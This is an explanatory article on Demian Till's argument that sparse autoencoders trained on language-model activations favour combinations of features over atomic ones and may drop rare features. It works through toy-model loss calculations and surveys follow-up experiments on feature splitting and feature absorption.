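# Demian Till's argument that sparse autoencoders learn combinations of features

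## What were sparse autoencoders expected to find?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those signals into parts that people can understand. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. In 2023, two research groups reported that SAEs could extract large numbers of meaningful parts from small language models. In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (2024), Demian Till doubted that the models themselves use these parts. Till argued that the training method favours common combinations of a model's own units over the individual units, and that it may miss rare units altogether.

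### Features as directions

For each token of text (a word or a piece of one), every layer of a language model computes a list of numbers called activations. A list of 512 activations is a vector, a point in a space of 512 dimensions. Each activation is the output of one artificial neuron, and most neurons don't stand for just one thing. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a study of a small language model at the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues found that a single neuron can respond to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

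One explanation comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). In their view, a network represents a feature, some property of the input such as "this text is in French", as a direction in the activation space. The activation vector is then a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Superposition means that the network stores more features than the space has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were common, a network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles, but when they were rare, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions.

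A small example shows why rarity matters. Suppose five directions of length 1 are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, and each feature is read by projecting the vector onto its direction. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, its own reading is 1, but interference gives the two neighbouring features readings of 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) even though they are absent. A later step in the network can subtract 0.31 from every reading and set any negative result to zero. This removes the false readings but reduces the true one to 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes how filtering out interference shrinks the real values. If features 1 and 3 occur together, each at strength 1, each has a reading of only 0.19. The subtraction removes both, and the only remaining reading is for feature 2, which is absent. The scheme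 therefore works as long as such collisions are rare. In a space of hundreds of dimensions, many more directions can be almost at right angles, and the interference between any two of them can be far smaller.

Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that neurons with several meanings do not prove it, and that methods like the SAE can extract interpretable directions even from networks without superposition.

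### The autoencoder and its loss

Suppose the hypothesis is right. A researcher can record the activation vectors but knows neither the directions nor how many there are. An SAE has to learn them from the vectors alone. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, it takes an activation vector x and computes

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)

x̂ = Df + b

The first line is the encoder. E is a matrix of weights, a and b are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is the activation of one latent, a unit of the SAE's hidden layer, and the latent fires when its activation is above zero. The second line is the decoder. D holds one direction of length 1 for each latent, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the directions of the latents that fire, each scaled by its latent's activation. The number of latents is the SAE's width. Bricken and colleagues call latents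 "features" and Till calls them "neurons". "Latent" is the safer word because it is disputed whether a latent matches a feature of the model.

Training adjusts the weights and offsets to minimise, on average over the data,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term of the training loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by a weight λ that the researcher picks. A larger λ makes the activations sparser but the reconstruction worse.

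Researchers want few latents to be active on each input, and the average number active is called L0. Training uses gradient descent, which changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, but such small changes usually leave the count of active latents the same. When an activation drops from 0.70 to 0.69, for example, that latent is still active. Barez and colleagues state this formally by noting that the derivative of L0 is zero almost everywhere. The L1 sum does fall, by 0.01, so penalizing it pushes every active latent steadily down and can bring the less useful ones to zero. But L1 is only a proxy for L0, since one latent at strength 2 and two latents at strength 1 have the same L1 but different L0. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a follow-up to Till's post from March 2024, contrasts the goal of few active latents with the penalty used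 in training, and suggests that the penalty may introduce failures of its own.

The decoder directions have a fixed length because otherwise the SAE could halve every activation and double every direction, which would halve the penalty without making any latent inactive. Bricken and colleagues gave the encoder and decoder separate weights, whereas Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used the same weights for both in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Separate weights let a latent fire based on one direction and add a different direction to the reconstruction, which Till's argument requires. Bricken and colleagues found that latents with similar decoder directions had less similar encoder directions, which helped keep them from firing on each other's inputs.

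### Why sparsity should have worked

Reconstruction error alone cannot identify the right directions, because many sets of directions can rebuild the same vectors. Suppose two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), usually occur one at a time. A pair of directions rotated by 45 degrees spans the same plane, but it needs two latents at 0.71 each to rebuild an input that contains only the first feature, which gives a sparsity penalty of 1.41λ. The original pair needs one latent at 1, which gives a penalty of λ. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the directions that generated the data. This example depends on the features usually occurring alone, and Till's objection starts from features that often occur together.

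An early experiment on artificial data was encouraging. Lee Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture, an AI safety company, generated random directions to serve as features, twice as many as the space had dimensions. They combined a few of these at a time into artificial activation vectors and trained an SAE on them. They had thought it plausible that the SAE would find directions that reconstructed the vectors well but had little to do with the originals. To their "slight surprise", the decoder's directions came close to the originals, even though some of the artificial features were correlated with one another. This held across almost a tenfold range of λ and for SAE widths from one to eight times the true number of features.

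Their measure, however, took the most similar decoder direction for each original direction and averaged these similarities, so it left out any decoder direction that was not the best match for an original. A wide SAE could therefore score well even if many of its latents stood for sums of features, provided every original also had a latent of its own. Cunningham and colleagues similarly aimed for every feature of the network to have a matching learned direction, without requiring every learned direction to match a feature. The Conjecture team also tried the method on a small language model, where the results differed enough from those on the toy data that they called for further experiments.

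### Anthropic's one-layer study

Bricken and colleagues then tested the method in more detail than anyone had before. They used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with only one layer, and studied the 512 neurons of its MLP, the part of the layer that transforms each token's vector separately. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 latents most closely.

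One of those latents responds to Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. No single neuron responds in the same way. When the researchers subtracted the latent's contribution from the activations, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. This is stronger evidence that the latent captures something the model uses because the SAE was trained only on activations, without information about what the model does with them.

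A blinded annotator rated a random sample of latents and neurons for interpretability on a 14-point scale, as a check against cherry-picked examples. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that the annotator could not even form a guess. The annotator was one of the paper's authors and the sample was small (162 latents and neurons), but automated ratings by Anthropic's language model Claude were also higher for latents. The 4,096-latent SAE also reconstructed the activations fairly faithfully. When its reconstructions replaced the real activations, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides.

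The latents had meanings, and at least some of them had effects, but the way they changed with the SAE's width was puzzling. The SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues used the term "feature splitting" for this pattern, in which several more specific latents replace one as the SAE gets wider.

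Their best-known case is the word "the". At width 512, one latent fires on "the" in mathematical prose and makes words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. At width 16,384, one latent fires on "the" in writing on abstract algebra and topology and makes "quotient" and "subgroup" more likely, while another fires on "the" in the physics of gravitation and fields and makes "gauge" and "Lagrangian" more likely. One of the wider SAEs had over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in particular contexts. The researchers had not expected to find so many context-specific latents for one word, or to find that related latents had similar decoder directions and so formed clusters in the activation space.

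"Towards Monosemanticity" conjectured that there is an ideal set of "true features" that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) would find if its width were unlimited. These features would form tight clusters of similar features. A narrow SAE has too few latents to represent each one separately, so it would learn coarser features that give a "summary" of the full set. If so, choosing the correct width matters less than one might fear, because SAEs of different widths describe the same features at different levels of detail.

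Bricken and colleagues also considered that the model might hold "the" and "physics" as two separate features, and that the SAE might be combining them. Using one unit for each pairing gives a sparser code than combining separate units, and they acknowledged that their L1 penalty "may be pushing the model too far towards sparsity". But they thought it likely that the model does use paired features to some extent, because these allow sharper predictions. With separate features, the model could only add a boost for words that follow "the" to a boost for words common in physics. A dedicated feature for "the" in physics can favour exactly the nouns that follow "the" in a physics text. Till disagreed and attributed feature splitting mostly to the SAE.

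### What counts as a true feature

Till borrowed the phrase "true features" from Anthropic and gave it a different anchor. In the Anthropic conjecture, the true features are whatever an SAE of unlimited width would return. For Till they belong to the model, and an SAE of any width can get them wrong. The post sets three conditions:

- A true feature is a linear direction in the activation space of a hidden layer that encodes one reasonably clear quantity, for instance the model's confidence that some concept is in play.
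- It plays a causal role, so that switching it on or off changes the model's output in a way people can make sense of.
- It is atomic. A sum of two true features is not automatically a true feature, even if it meets the other two conditions.

The argument depends almost entirely on the third condition. A latent for "the" in physics writing meets the first two, because it has a clear meaning and its direction affects what the model predicts next. Bricken and colleagues tested their latents for meaning and effect, but those tests cannot show whether a latent is one unit of the model or two units added together.

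Till called the definition rough and said that none was universally accepted. Elhage and colleagues had already considered three working definitions of a feature and warned against settling on one too early. Researchers still disagreed years after Till's post. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers mean by the word: single neurons, directions, the learned directions of an SAE, and the components of a circuit (a subnetwork that produces some behaviour). Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. Their definition doesn't require features to be atomic, so "the" in physics could qualify.

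Till published the post on 22 February 2024, four and a half months after the Anthropic study, on LessWrong, a web forum where much interpretability research first appears. The post responded to the study's report of feature splitting, which Till thought a flaw in the SAE's training could explain. Joseph Bloom and James Oldfield commented on drafts. Till did not train an SAE for the post, but argued from an illustrated example with three features and from Anthropic's published results.

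## Why would an autoencoder learn a combination instead of its parts?

In *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, Till imagined a hidden layer with only three true features. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, in roughly fixed proportions, while feature 3 is rare. Ideally, an SAE with three latents trained on this layer would learn one feature per latent. Till argued that it may instead learn one latent for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone and one for the two together, leaving none for feature 3.

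Till argued that the researcher would then learn nothing about feature 3, and would probably give the combination latent a sensible description without noticing that it stands for two features.

### When the combination has the lower loss

The post gives no figures for this case, so the numbers here are only an illustration. The three feature directions f₁, f₂ and f₃ are at right angles to each other, each feature has strength 1 whenever it is present, and feature 3 occurs only by itself. Decoder directions have length 1, as before.

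When features 1 and 2 occur together, the activation vector is f₁ + f₂. Two separate latents reconstruct it exactly by firing at 1 each, for a total L1 penalty of 2λ. A single combination latent with direction (f₁ + f₂)/√2 also reconstructs it exactly by firing at √2, for a penalty of √2·λ, or about 1.41λ. The combination therefore reduces the penalty by (2 − √2)λ, about 0.59λ, every time the two features occur together.

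Inputs with only feature 1 or only feature 2 cost λ under either set of latents. On feature 3, an SAE with a latent for it pays λ, whereas an SAE without one rebuilds nothing and pays a squared error of 1. Losing feature 3 thus costs 1 − λ per occurrence. If p₁₂ is how often features 1 and 2 occur together and p₃ is how often feature 3 occurs, the combination gives the lower average loss when

λ(2 − √2)·p₁₂ > (1 − λ)·p₃

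With λ = 0.2 and p₁₂ = 0.10, the left side of the inequality is 0.0117. If feature 3 occurs on 1% of inputs, the right side is 0.008, and the SAE does better by dropping feature 3. At 2%, the right side is 0.016, and the SAE does better with the true features. At this λ, features 1 and 2 have to occur together about seven times as often as feature 3 occurs for dropping it to be better. Till called the extra reconstruction error the most obvious counterargument, but it fails when feature 3 is rare enough, because the extra error occurs only on inputs that contain feature 3.

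These figures ignore shrinkage, the tendency of the L1 penalty to make latents fire too weakly. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives a simple example where an SAE with λ = 1 reconstructs a single feature of size 1 as 1/2. In the three-feature example, shrinkage lowers the break-even frequency of feature 3 from 1.46% to 1.32%, so the results at 1% and 2% stay the same.

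Small adjustments would not necessarily bring the lost feature back. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derived conditions that the best possible set of latents must satisfy. One result is that a missing feature can remain stably in the reconstruction error if it varies enough while each latent is off. Feature 3 fits this description because it is sometimes present and sometimes absent while any given latent is off.

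Like the L1 penalty, a low L0 can push an SAE toward learning combinations. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes toy models in which, at a low L0, an SAE with exactly the right latents reconstructed its inputs worse than an SAE that mixed correlated features. The three-feature example shows why. If only one latent may fire, a latent for feature 1 recovers half of f₁ + f₂, and a combination latent recovers all of it.

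### Can the encoder do this?

The saving disappears if all three latents fire when features 1 and 2 coincide. Till therefore noted that the encoder would need thresholds and inhibitory weights, meaning negative weights through which the presence of feature 2 silences the latent for feature 1, and vice versa. In the comments on Till's post, a reader asked for the actual biases. Feature 1 alone already has a component of 1/2 along f₁ + f₂, the reader pointed out, so the combination latent needs a bias below −1/2 to stay silent on it. Another commenter answered with a few lines of code. Rescaled to suit decoder directions of length 1, that encoder is

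h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₁₂ = √2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

where x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of features 1 and 2 in the input. Exactly one latent fires on each input that contains either feature:

| Features present | h₁ | h₂ | h₁₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | √2 |
| 3 only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Till assumed separate encoder and decoder weights because the first latent's encoder direction, (1, −1), differs from its decoder direction, (1, 0). With shared weights, both would be (1, 0). The latent's value before thresholding would then be 1 whether or not feature 2 was present, so no threshold could distinguish the two cases.

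The commenter who supplied the code thought the encoder's directions were orthogonal, although two of them are exact opposites, and doubted that a penalty on similar directions could detect the combination. Till replied that the penalty would apply to the decoder. In the decoder, the combination latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of its parts.

The construction is exact only because the feature strengths take such simple values. If both features are present at 0.5, no latent fires and the SAE loses the whole input. If feature 1 occurs alone at 1.5, the combination latent fires when it shouldn't. Ideally the combination latent's activation would be √2 times the smaller of x₁ and x₂, which is the part the two features share, but a single ReLU of a weighted sum can't compute the smaller of two numbers.

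This is an instance of a general limit. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that the usual SAE encoder is too simple for accurate sparse inference, even on solvable problems. According to Dorrell, this encoder can match the ideal activations when the decoder directions are orthogonal, or in some cases when no two of them have a positive dot product. Neither case applies to combination latents, because their directions have positive dot products with those of their parts. A real SAE may therefore achieve a smaller saving than calculated.

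### Till's account of feature splitting

Till used the same reasoning to explain feature splitting. Suppose Anthropic's one-layer model has separate, nearly orthogonal features for the word "the", for mathematical prose and for physics writing. "The" often occurs in both kinds of text, so an SAE can reduce its L1 penalty by learning one latent for "the" in mathematics and another for "the" in physics. It might also keep latents for the three parts. But if its combinations cover almost every context in which "the" appears, a latent for "the" alone is redundant. Till thought this might be why the Anthropic team found so many context-specific latents for the word.

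An SAE's width determines how rare a combination can be and still get a latent. A narrow SAE may have room for a latent for "the" in mathematical prose across all branches, while a wider one can add separate latents for "the" in topology and in abstract algebra. Suppose "the", mathematics and topology are orthogonal features of strength 1. When all three are present, the sparsity penalty is 3λ with separate latents, 2.41λ with the narrow SAE's combination plus a topology latent, and 1.73λ with a single latent for all three.

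The account also explains why related latents point in similar directions. Two pairs that share one feature, such as "the" in mathematics and "the" in physics, have a cosine similarity of 0.5 even if all the underlying features are at right angles. Two triples that share two features have a similarity of 0.67. Till suggested that latents form whole clusters because each text tends to stay on one topic, so the same group of features keeps occurring together.

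Anthropic interpreted the specific latents as closer to the model's own features and the general ones as summaries of them. Both this interpretation and Till's predict finer latents in wider SAEs, so finding more splitting wouldn't show which is right. If Till is right, the direction for "the" in mathematical prose should be roughly a weighted sum of a direction for "the" and a direction for mathematical prose, and the same arithmetic should work for other groups of latents. Till proposed checking this in an SAE trained with the penalty on similar directions. If the model has a dedicated feature for the pairing, the sum should miss part of that feature's effect.

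Some details of the Anthropic study fit Till's account well. Bricken and colleagues found that small SAEs had latents for a context alone or a token alone, which were replaced in larger SAEs by latents for a token in a particular context. They also noted that latents refined in a more complex pattern than a tree, because they could merge as well as split from one width to the next. Latents would do this if they represented overlapping combinations of the same parts.

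Bricken and colleagues also made an argument that counts against Till. Their narrow SAEs had latents that fired on every instance of a single token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. The model could get the same effect from simple statistics about which token follows which, so such a feature would use MLP capacity for no benefit. They concluded that the model has many features for "P" in different contexts, which a narrow SAE lumps together. The same objection applies to a bare feature for "the". It isn't decisive, because the MLP activations might carry the token's identity as a component of something else.

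Till's argument is harder to apply to base64. The single base64 latent split into one that fires more on letters, one that fires more on digits, and one that fires on strings that encode ordinary ASCII text. "Digit" could well be a feature in its own right, so the digit latent could be a combination of "base64" and "digit". But "encodes ASCII text" means little outside an encoding such as base64, so it looks like a subtype of base64 rather than an independent feature.

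Even then, the split wouldn't show that the model lacks a general base64 feature. Dorrell considers a specific feature, "labrador", that is active only when a general one, "dog", is active. An optimal set of latents can't contain both in that form unless their directions coincide. Instead, it contains latents that are never active together, such as "labrador" and "dog of another breed". Dorrell tested the underlying condition on all pairs of some 3,700 latents in an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, and found no violations. An SAE would therefore tend to split a general feature from its subtypes even if the model represented both, so splitting alone is weak evidence for Anthropic's reading. It is equally weak evidence that the split latents are sums of independent features, as Till's account requires.

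### Splitting without limit

A commenter on Till's post took the reasoning to its extreme, arguing that an SAE with unlimited width and data could reconstruct every input perfectly with a single active latent. Each latent would stand for one input and have no connection with any other, so the SAE would discard all the structure in the data. The commenter concluded that reconstruction and sparsity are not what researchers fundamentally care about, though they may still be a useful starting point at practical widths. Splitting features that far would take exponentially many latents. Splitting too much might also be less of a problem than splitting too little, because researchers can still trace a model's circuits if an SAE splits some features into smaller pieces.

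Till doubted that such an SAE could reach perfect sparsity. He argued that with only one hidden layer, a latent for one input direction would also fire on nearby directions unless all inputs had the same magnitude. Suppose a latent detects an input of length 1 in some direction by firing when the input's component along that direction exceeds 0.99. An input of length 2 that points 45 degrees away has a component of 1.41, so it also activates the latent. Changing the latent's direction or threshold can sometimes help, but no choice can isolate the short input if longer ones surround it on all sides.

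Dorrell later showed that, with enough latents, assigning one to each data point is an optimal solution of the training objective. If an input activates two latents with different directions, a single latent aligned with that input can reconstruct it equally well with a lower L1 penalty. This is the three-feature example taken to its limit, and it supports the commenter's view of the objective. But Dorrell's proof allows any non-negative activations, including ones that a single ReLU layer can't compute, so it doesn't refute Till's point about the encoder.

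Till mostly agreed with the commenter on the choice between too much splitting and too little, but saw two drawbacks. Researchers would have to work out how to break the combinations apart again, and they might never see the rarer features, even inside a combination. The second drawback is more serious for anyone who wants a complete inventory of a model's features, because no analysis of the latents can recover a feature that none of them contains.

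### What the argument takes for granted

The example relies on atomic features being nearly orthogonal. If the directions of features 1 and 2 had a cosine similarity of 0.5, the combination would save only 0.27λ each time the two features occur together, instead of 0.59λ. Till expected a model to keep its features as close to orthogonal as possible to limit interference. Bricken and colleagues expected features to form tight clusters, because features with similar effects on the output should have similar directions. The two sides therefore disagree partly about the geometry that Till assumed, and the example can't settle that question.

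It is easier to accept that features often occur together, since words and topics plainly do so in text, than that they occur in fixed proportions, which Till assumed only for simplicity. But combination latents can still lower the sparsity penalty when the proportions vary. Suppose feature 1 is present at 1 and feature 2 at 0.5. Separate latents give a penalty of 1.5λ. Using the equal-parts combination latent, with the latent for feature 1 supplying the rest, reduces it to 1.21λ, and adding a second combination latent that matches this mixture exactly would reduce it to 1.12λ. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) derives the related result that an extra decoder direction can lower the best achievable loss even when the existing directions already span the data.

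Till inferred that an SAE with a fourth latent might use it for another mixture of features 1 and 2 and still fail to represent feature 3. This is possible, but at λ = 0.2 the mixture would have to be about 45 times as common as feature 3, compared with seven times for the first combination. The second combination lowers the loss by only 0.018 each time its mixture occurs, while missing feature 3 raises the loss by 0.8 each time.

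The largest gap in the argument is between the objective and the training. The inequality shows which of two sets of latents has the lower loss, but not that gradient descent will find that set or that no third set is better. Under Dorrell's conditions, a set with one latent per true feature can pass the basic test of stability if, for instance, each feature sometimes occurs alone, sometimes no feature occurs, and the features are rare enough overall. Training that came close to such a set might stay there even if combinations had a lower loss. Till drew the same distinction when commenting on a follow-up experiment, writing that the post was mainly about an objective that differs from what researchers want, and that SAEs' failure to reach that objective's optimum was an additional problem.

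Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found that this gap can be wide. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with 256 features in 64 dimensions. In most settings, some features occurred only when a partner feature did. Theory shows that with just two features nested in this way, the exact objective is lowest when a latent merges them. However, none of the SAEs contained a merged pair, and none recovered all the features. They reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, but their activations were 10 to 28 times as dense as those of the true features. Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing. The strongest penalty in the study, though, corresponds to λ = 0.02 in the loss used here, a tenth of the value in the three-feature example, so the pressure to merge was comparatively weak.

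## Did trained autoencoders behave as Till predicted?

Three weeks after Till's post, Evan Anders, Clement Neo, Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and Jessica Howard tested its main prediction in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so they trained SAEs on a toy network whose features they had chosen. A commenter on Till's post had already shown a small example in which an SAE learned none of the individual features, but thought it was too small to prove anything about larger models.

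### Pairs of colours and shapes

Anders and colleagues based their data on the idea that an object has both a colour and a shape. The data had two sets of features, x₁ and x₂ in one and y₁ and y₂ in the other, and every input contained exactly one feature from each set. They trained a toy network to compress the four features into two hidden dimensions and then recover them. The network stored x₁ and x₂ in opposite directions along one axis, and y₁ and y₂ in opposite directions along a perpendicular axis. An SAE with four latents could therefore learn either the four features or the four pairs of one x and one y.

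The SAEs mostly learned the pairings. When the two features in an input always had the same strength, only one of five SAEs trained with the same settings found even a single true feature, and changing the learning rate or λ didn't fix this. When the strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned the pairings even more cleanly. A few SAEs with a high learning rate and a small λ found the separate features, but repeat runs that learned pairings reached a lower loss. The team then let 75% of the inputs contain just one feature. More SAEs found the true features, but others still learned pairings, and no range of settings reliably prevented this.

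### Was there a right answer to find?

One commenter thought the SAEs had succeeded. An SAE receives only the activation vectors, and nothing in these vectors showed which axes the researchers had used to generate them. The same vectors can be described with axes turned by 45 degrees, and many of the SAEs learned those axes.

A second commenter argued that the diagonals were the natural directions of the data. When paired features have equal strength, every activation vector lies on a diagonal, so one diagonal latent can reconstruct it alone. When the strengths vary independently, the vectors fill a square, which extends furthest along its diagonals. The commenter called the diagonals the principal components (the directions of greatest variance). The variance of such a square is actually the same in every direction, but the L1 penalty is lower with diagonal latents. For two features of strengths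 a and b, the L1 sum is a + b with the original directions and √2 times the larger strength with the diagonals. If both strengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, these sums average 1 and 0.94, so the diagonals lower the penalty by 6%, even though both sets need two active latents for almost every input.

Anders accepted the criticism that the real features of the equal-strength data were not the intended ones. After a month of further attempts, Anders no longer thought that two sets of mutually exclusive features were the best way to study the problem.

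The objection doesn't fully answer Till's concern about SAEs, though. The toy network's output weights recover each of the four features separately, so by Till's definition these are the features the network uses. If the activations alone can't reveal them, an SAE trained on activations can't be relied on to find the features a model uses.

The inputs with a single feature reveal the original axes. If 25% of inputs contain pairs and the strengths are independent, the average L1 sum is 0.63 for the original directions and 0.77 for the diagonals. An SAE that learned the diagonals in this setting had therefore reached the solution with the higher L1 sum, which is evidence of poor training rather than of the flawed objective that Till described. Till saw poor training in the equal-strength runs too, and suspected that having so few dimensions made it easy to get stuck. Anders replied that larger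 SAEs seemed to do better in preliminary runs.

The experiment also didn't test whether SAEs miss rare features. All four features were equally common, and the SAEs' directions generally covered the whole plane. Till suggested further runs with features of different frequencies.

### When one feature implies another

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a cleaner case. The team generated vectors from four features at right angles to each other in 50 dimensions, each with strength 1. Feature 0 occurred in 25% of inputs, and features 1, 2 and 3 in 5% each. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. The team then let feature 1 occur only with feature 0, just as the word "short" always starts with S.

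The SAE now learned a combination. The latent for feature 1 had the decoder direction (f₀ + f₁)/√2, and it fired at 1.42, about √2, when both features were present. The latent for feature 0 still had the correct decoder direction, but a negative encoder weight for feature 1 kept it from firing on those inputs. Chanin and colleagues called this feature absorption, in which a general latent doesn't fire on some inputs it should cover because a more specific latent's decoder direction already includes the general feature's direction. The latents for features 2 and 3 were unaffected.

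In Till's example, the SAE has to leave out a feature, but here it doesn't. Till's features 1 and 2 fire in three patterns (each alone, or both together), so covering them takes all three latents and leaves none for feature 3. In a hierarchy, the specific feature occurs only with the general one, so there are just two patterns: the general feature alone, or both together. Two latents are enough to cover these, and the SAE can still reconstruct every input perfectly.

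Because the combination adds no reconstruction error, even a tiny sparsity penalty favours it. Chanin and colleagues used a λ of 0.00003. At that value, dropping feature 3 in Till's example would lower the loss only if features 1 and 2 occurred together about 57,000 times as often as feature 3.

The team also proved that absorption lowers the loss in a family of SAEs where a number δ, from 0 to 1, sets the degree of absorption. The general latent has the encoder direction f₀ − δf₁, and the specific latent has the decoder direction f₁ + δf₀. When both features are present, the general latent fires at 1 − δ and the specific one at 1. The reconstruction is f₀ + f₁ for every δ, but the L1 sum is 2 − δ, so the penalty falls as absorption increases.

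The proof overstates the saving because it lets the specific latent's decoder direction grow to a length of √2. If the length stays at 1, the L1 sum is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to 1.41 rather than from 2 to 1. The sum still keeps decreasing as δ increases, so the conclusion holds. The saving at full absorption is 0.59λ, the same as for the combination in Till's example.

Absorption was weaker when the strength of feature 0 varied or when feature 1 sometimes occurred without feature 0. The table shows how the two latents responded when both features were present.

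| Setting | Strength of feature 0 | Strength of feature 1 | General latent | Specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strengths, strict hierarchy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.42 |
| Feature 0 varies in strength | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| Feature 0 varies in strength | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| Feature 0 varies in strength | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |
| Feature 1 occurs alone 5% of the time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |

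A single latent can add the two features only in a fixed proportion, so the general latent fires weakly to supply whatever is missing. The last row matters most for Till's account of feature splitting. The word "the" often occurs outside physics writing, and physics writing contains many other words, so the exception rate for this pairing is far above 5%.

Absorption doesn't require an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in an SAE that instead limited the average number of active latents. But a hierarchy doesn't guarantee absorption in a trained SAE, since Plascencia found no merged pairs among nested features. The typical latent in those SAEs had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 with its closest feature, below the 0.95 Plascencia required for recovery. Plascencia ran only 10 of the 165 planned settings.

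### A latent that misses "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models by testing whether SAEs had latents for the first letter of a word, a convenient test because the right answer is always known. They mainly studied Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using public SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. For each letter they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns a direction from labelled activations, and used that direction as a stand-in for the true feature. None of the SAEs had latents that identified first letters as well as the probes did.

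One latent seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.81. But it didn't fire on "short", even though the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. A different latent, specific to "short", fired instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

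The team then checked whether the model relied on this contribution. They set one latent at a time to zero and measured how far the model's score for S fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Zeroing the "short" latent lowered this relative score by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. After they took the probe's direction out of the "short" latent, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The latent for "short" therefore contained the information that the word starts with S.

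To measure how common this is, the team defined an absorption rate:

1. For each letter, find the latents that together serve as its detector. This keeps ordinary feature splitting, such as separate latents for "L" and "l", from counting as absorption.
2. Find the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are silent.
3. Estimate the effect of removing each active latent. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect leads the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
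4. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words with that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

The absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. According to Shi and colleagues, mean rates reached about 0.35. Every SAE the team tested showed some absorption, including those it trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The true level is probably higher, because the measure leaves out general latents that fire weakly and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. The measure also can't be used after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to another position in the text.

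Shi and colleagues note that the detailed experiment on "short" covers one latent in one SAE, and that the rates depend on probes rather than the model's own units. The first limitation is less serious than it sounds, because the absorption rate counts a word only when there is also an estimated effect on the model's output. The second is harder to answer, because the experiments show that the probe's direction has a clear meaning and affects the output, but not that it is atomic, Till's third condition for a true feature.

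### Taking latents apart

Till had suggested testing whether the direction for "the" in mathematical prose was roughly the sum of directions for its parts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) ran a broader version of this test in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They trained a second SAE, or "meta-SAE", on the decoder directions of a 49,152-latent SAE for GPT-2 small, instead of on the model's activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and represented each original direction as a sum of about four of its own directions.

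Many of the parts made sense. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for rugby had parts that included sports, Ireland and words that start with R. In a check on 1,000 latents, a language model was given descriptions of a latent's parts and picked the matching latent out of five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

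The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width, which suggests that some latents in wide SAEs are combinations of latents from narrower ones. Leask and colleagues also compared SAEs of different widths directly and found latents in wider SAEs that were similar to several latents in a narrower one. This fits Till's prediction better than the idea that each general latent simply splits into more specific ones.

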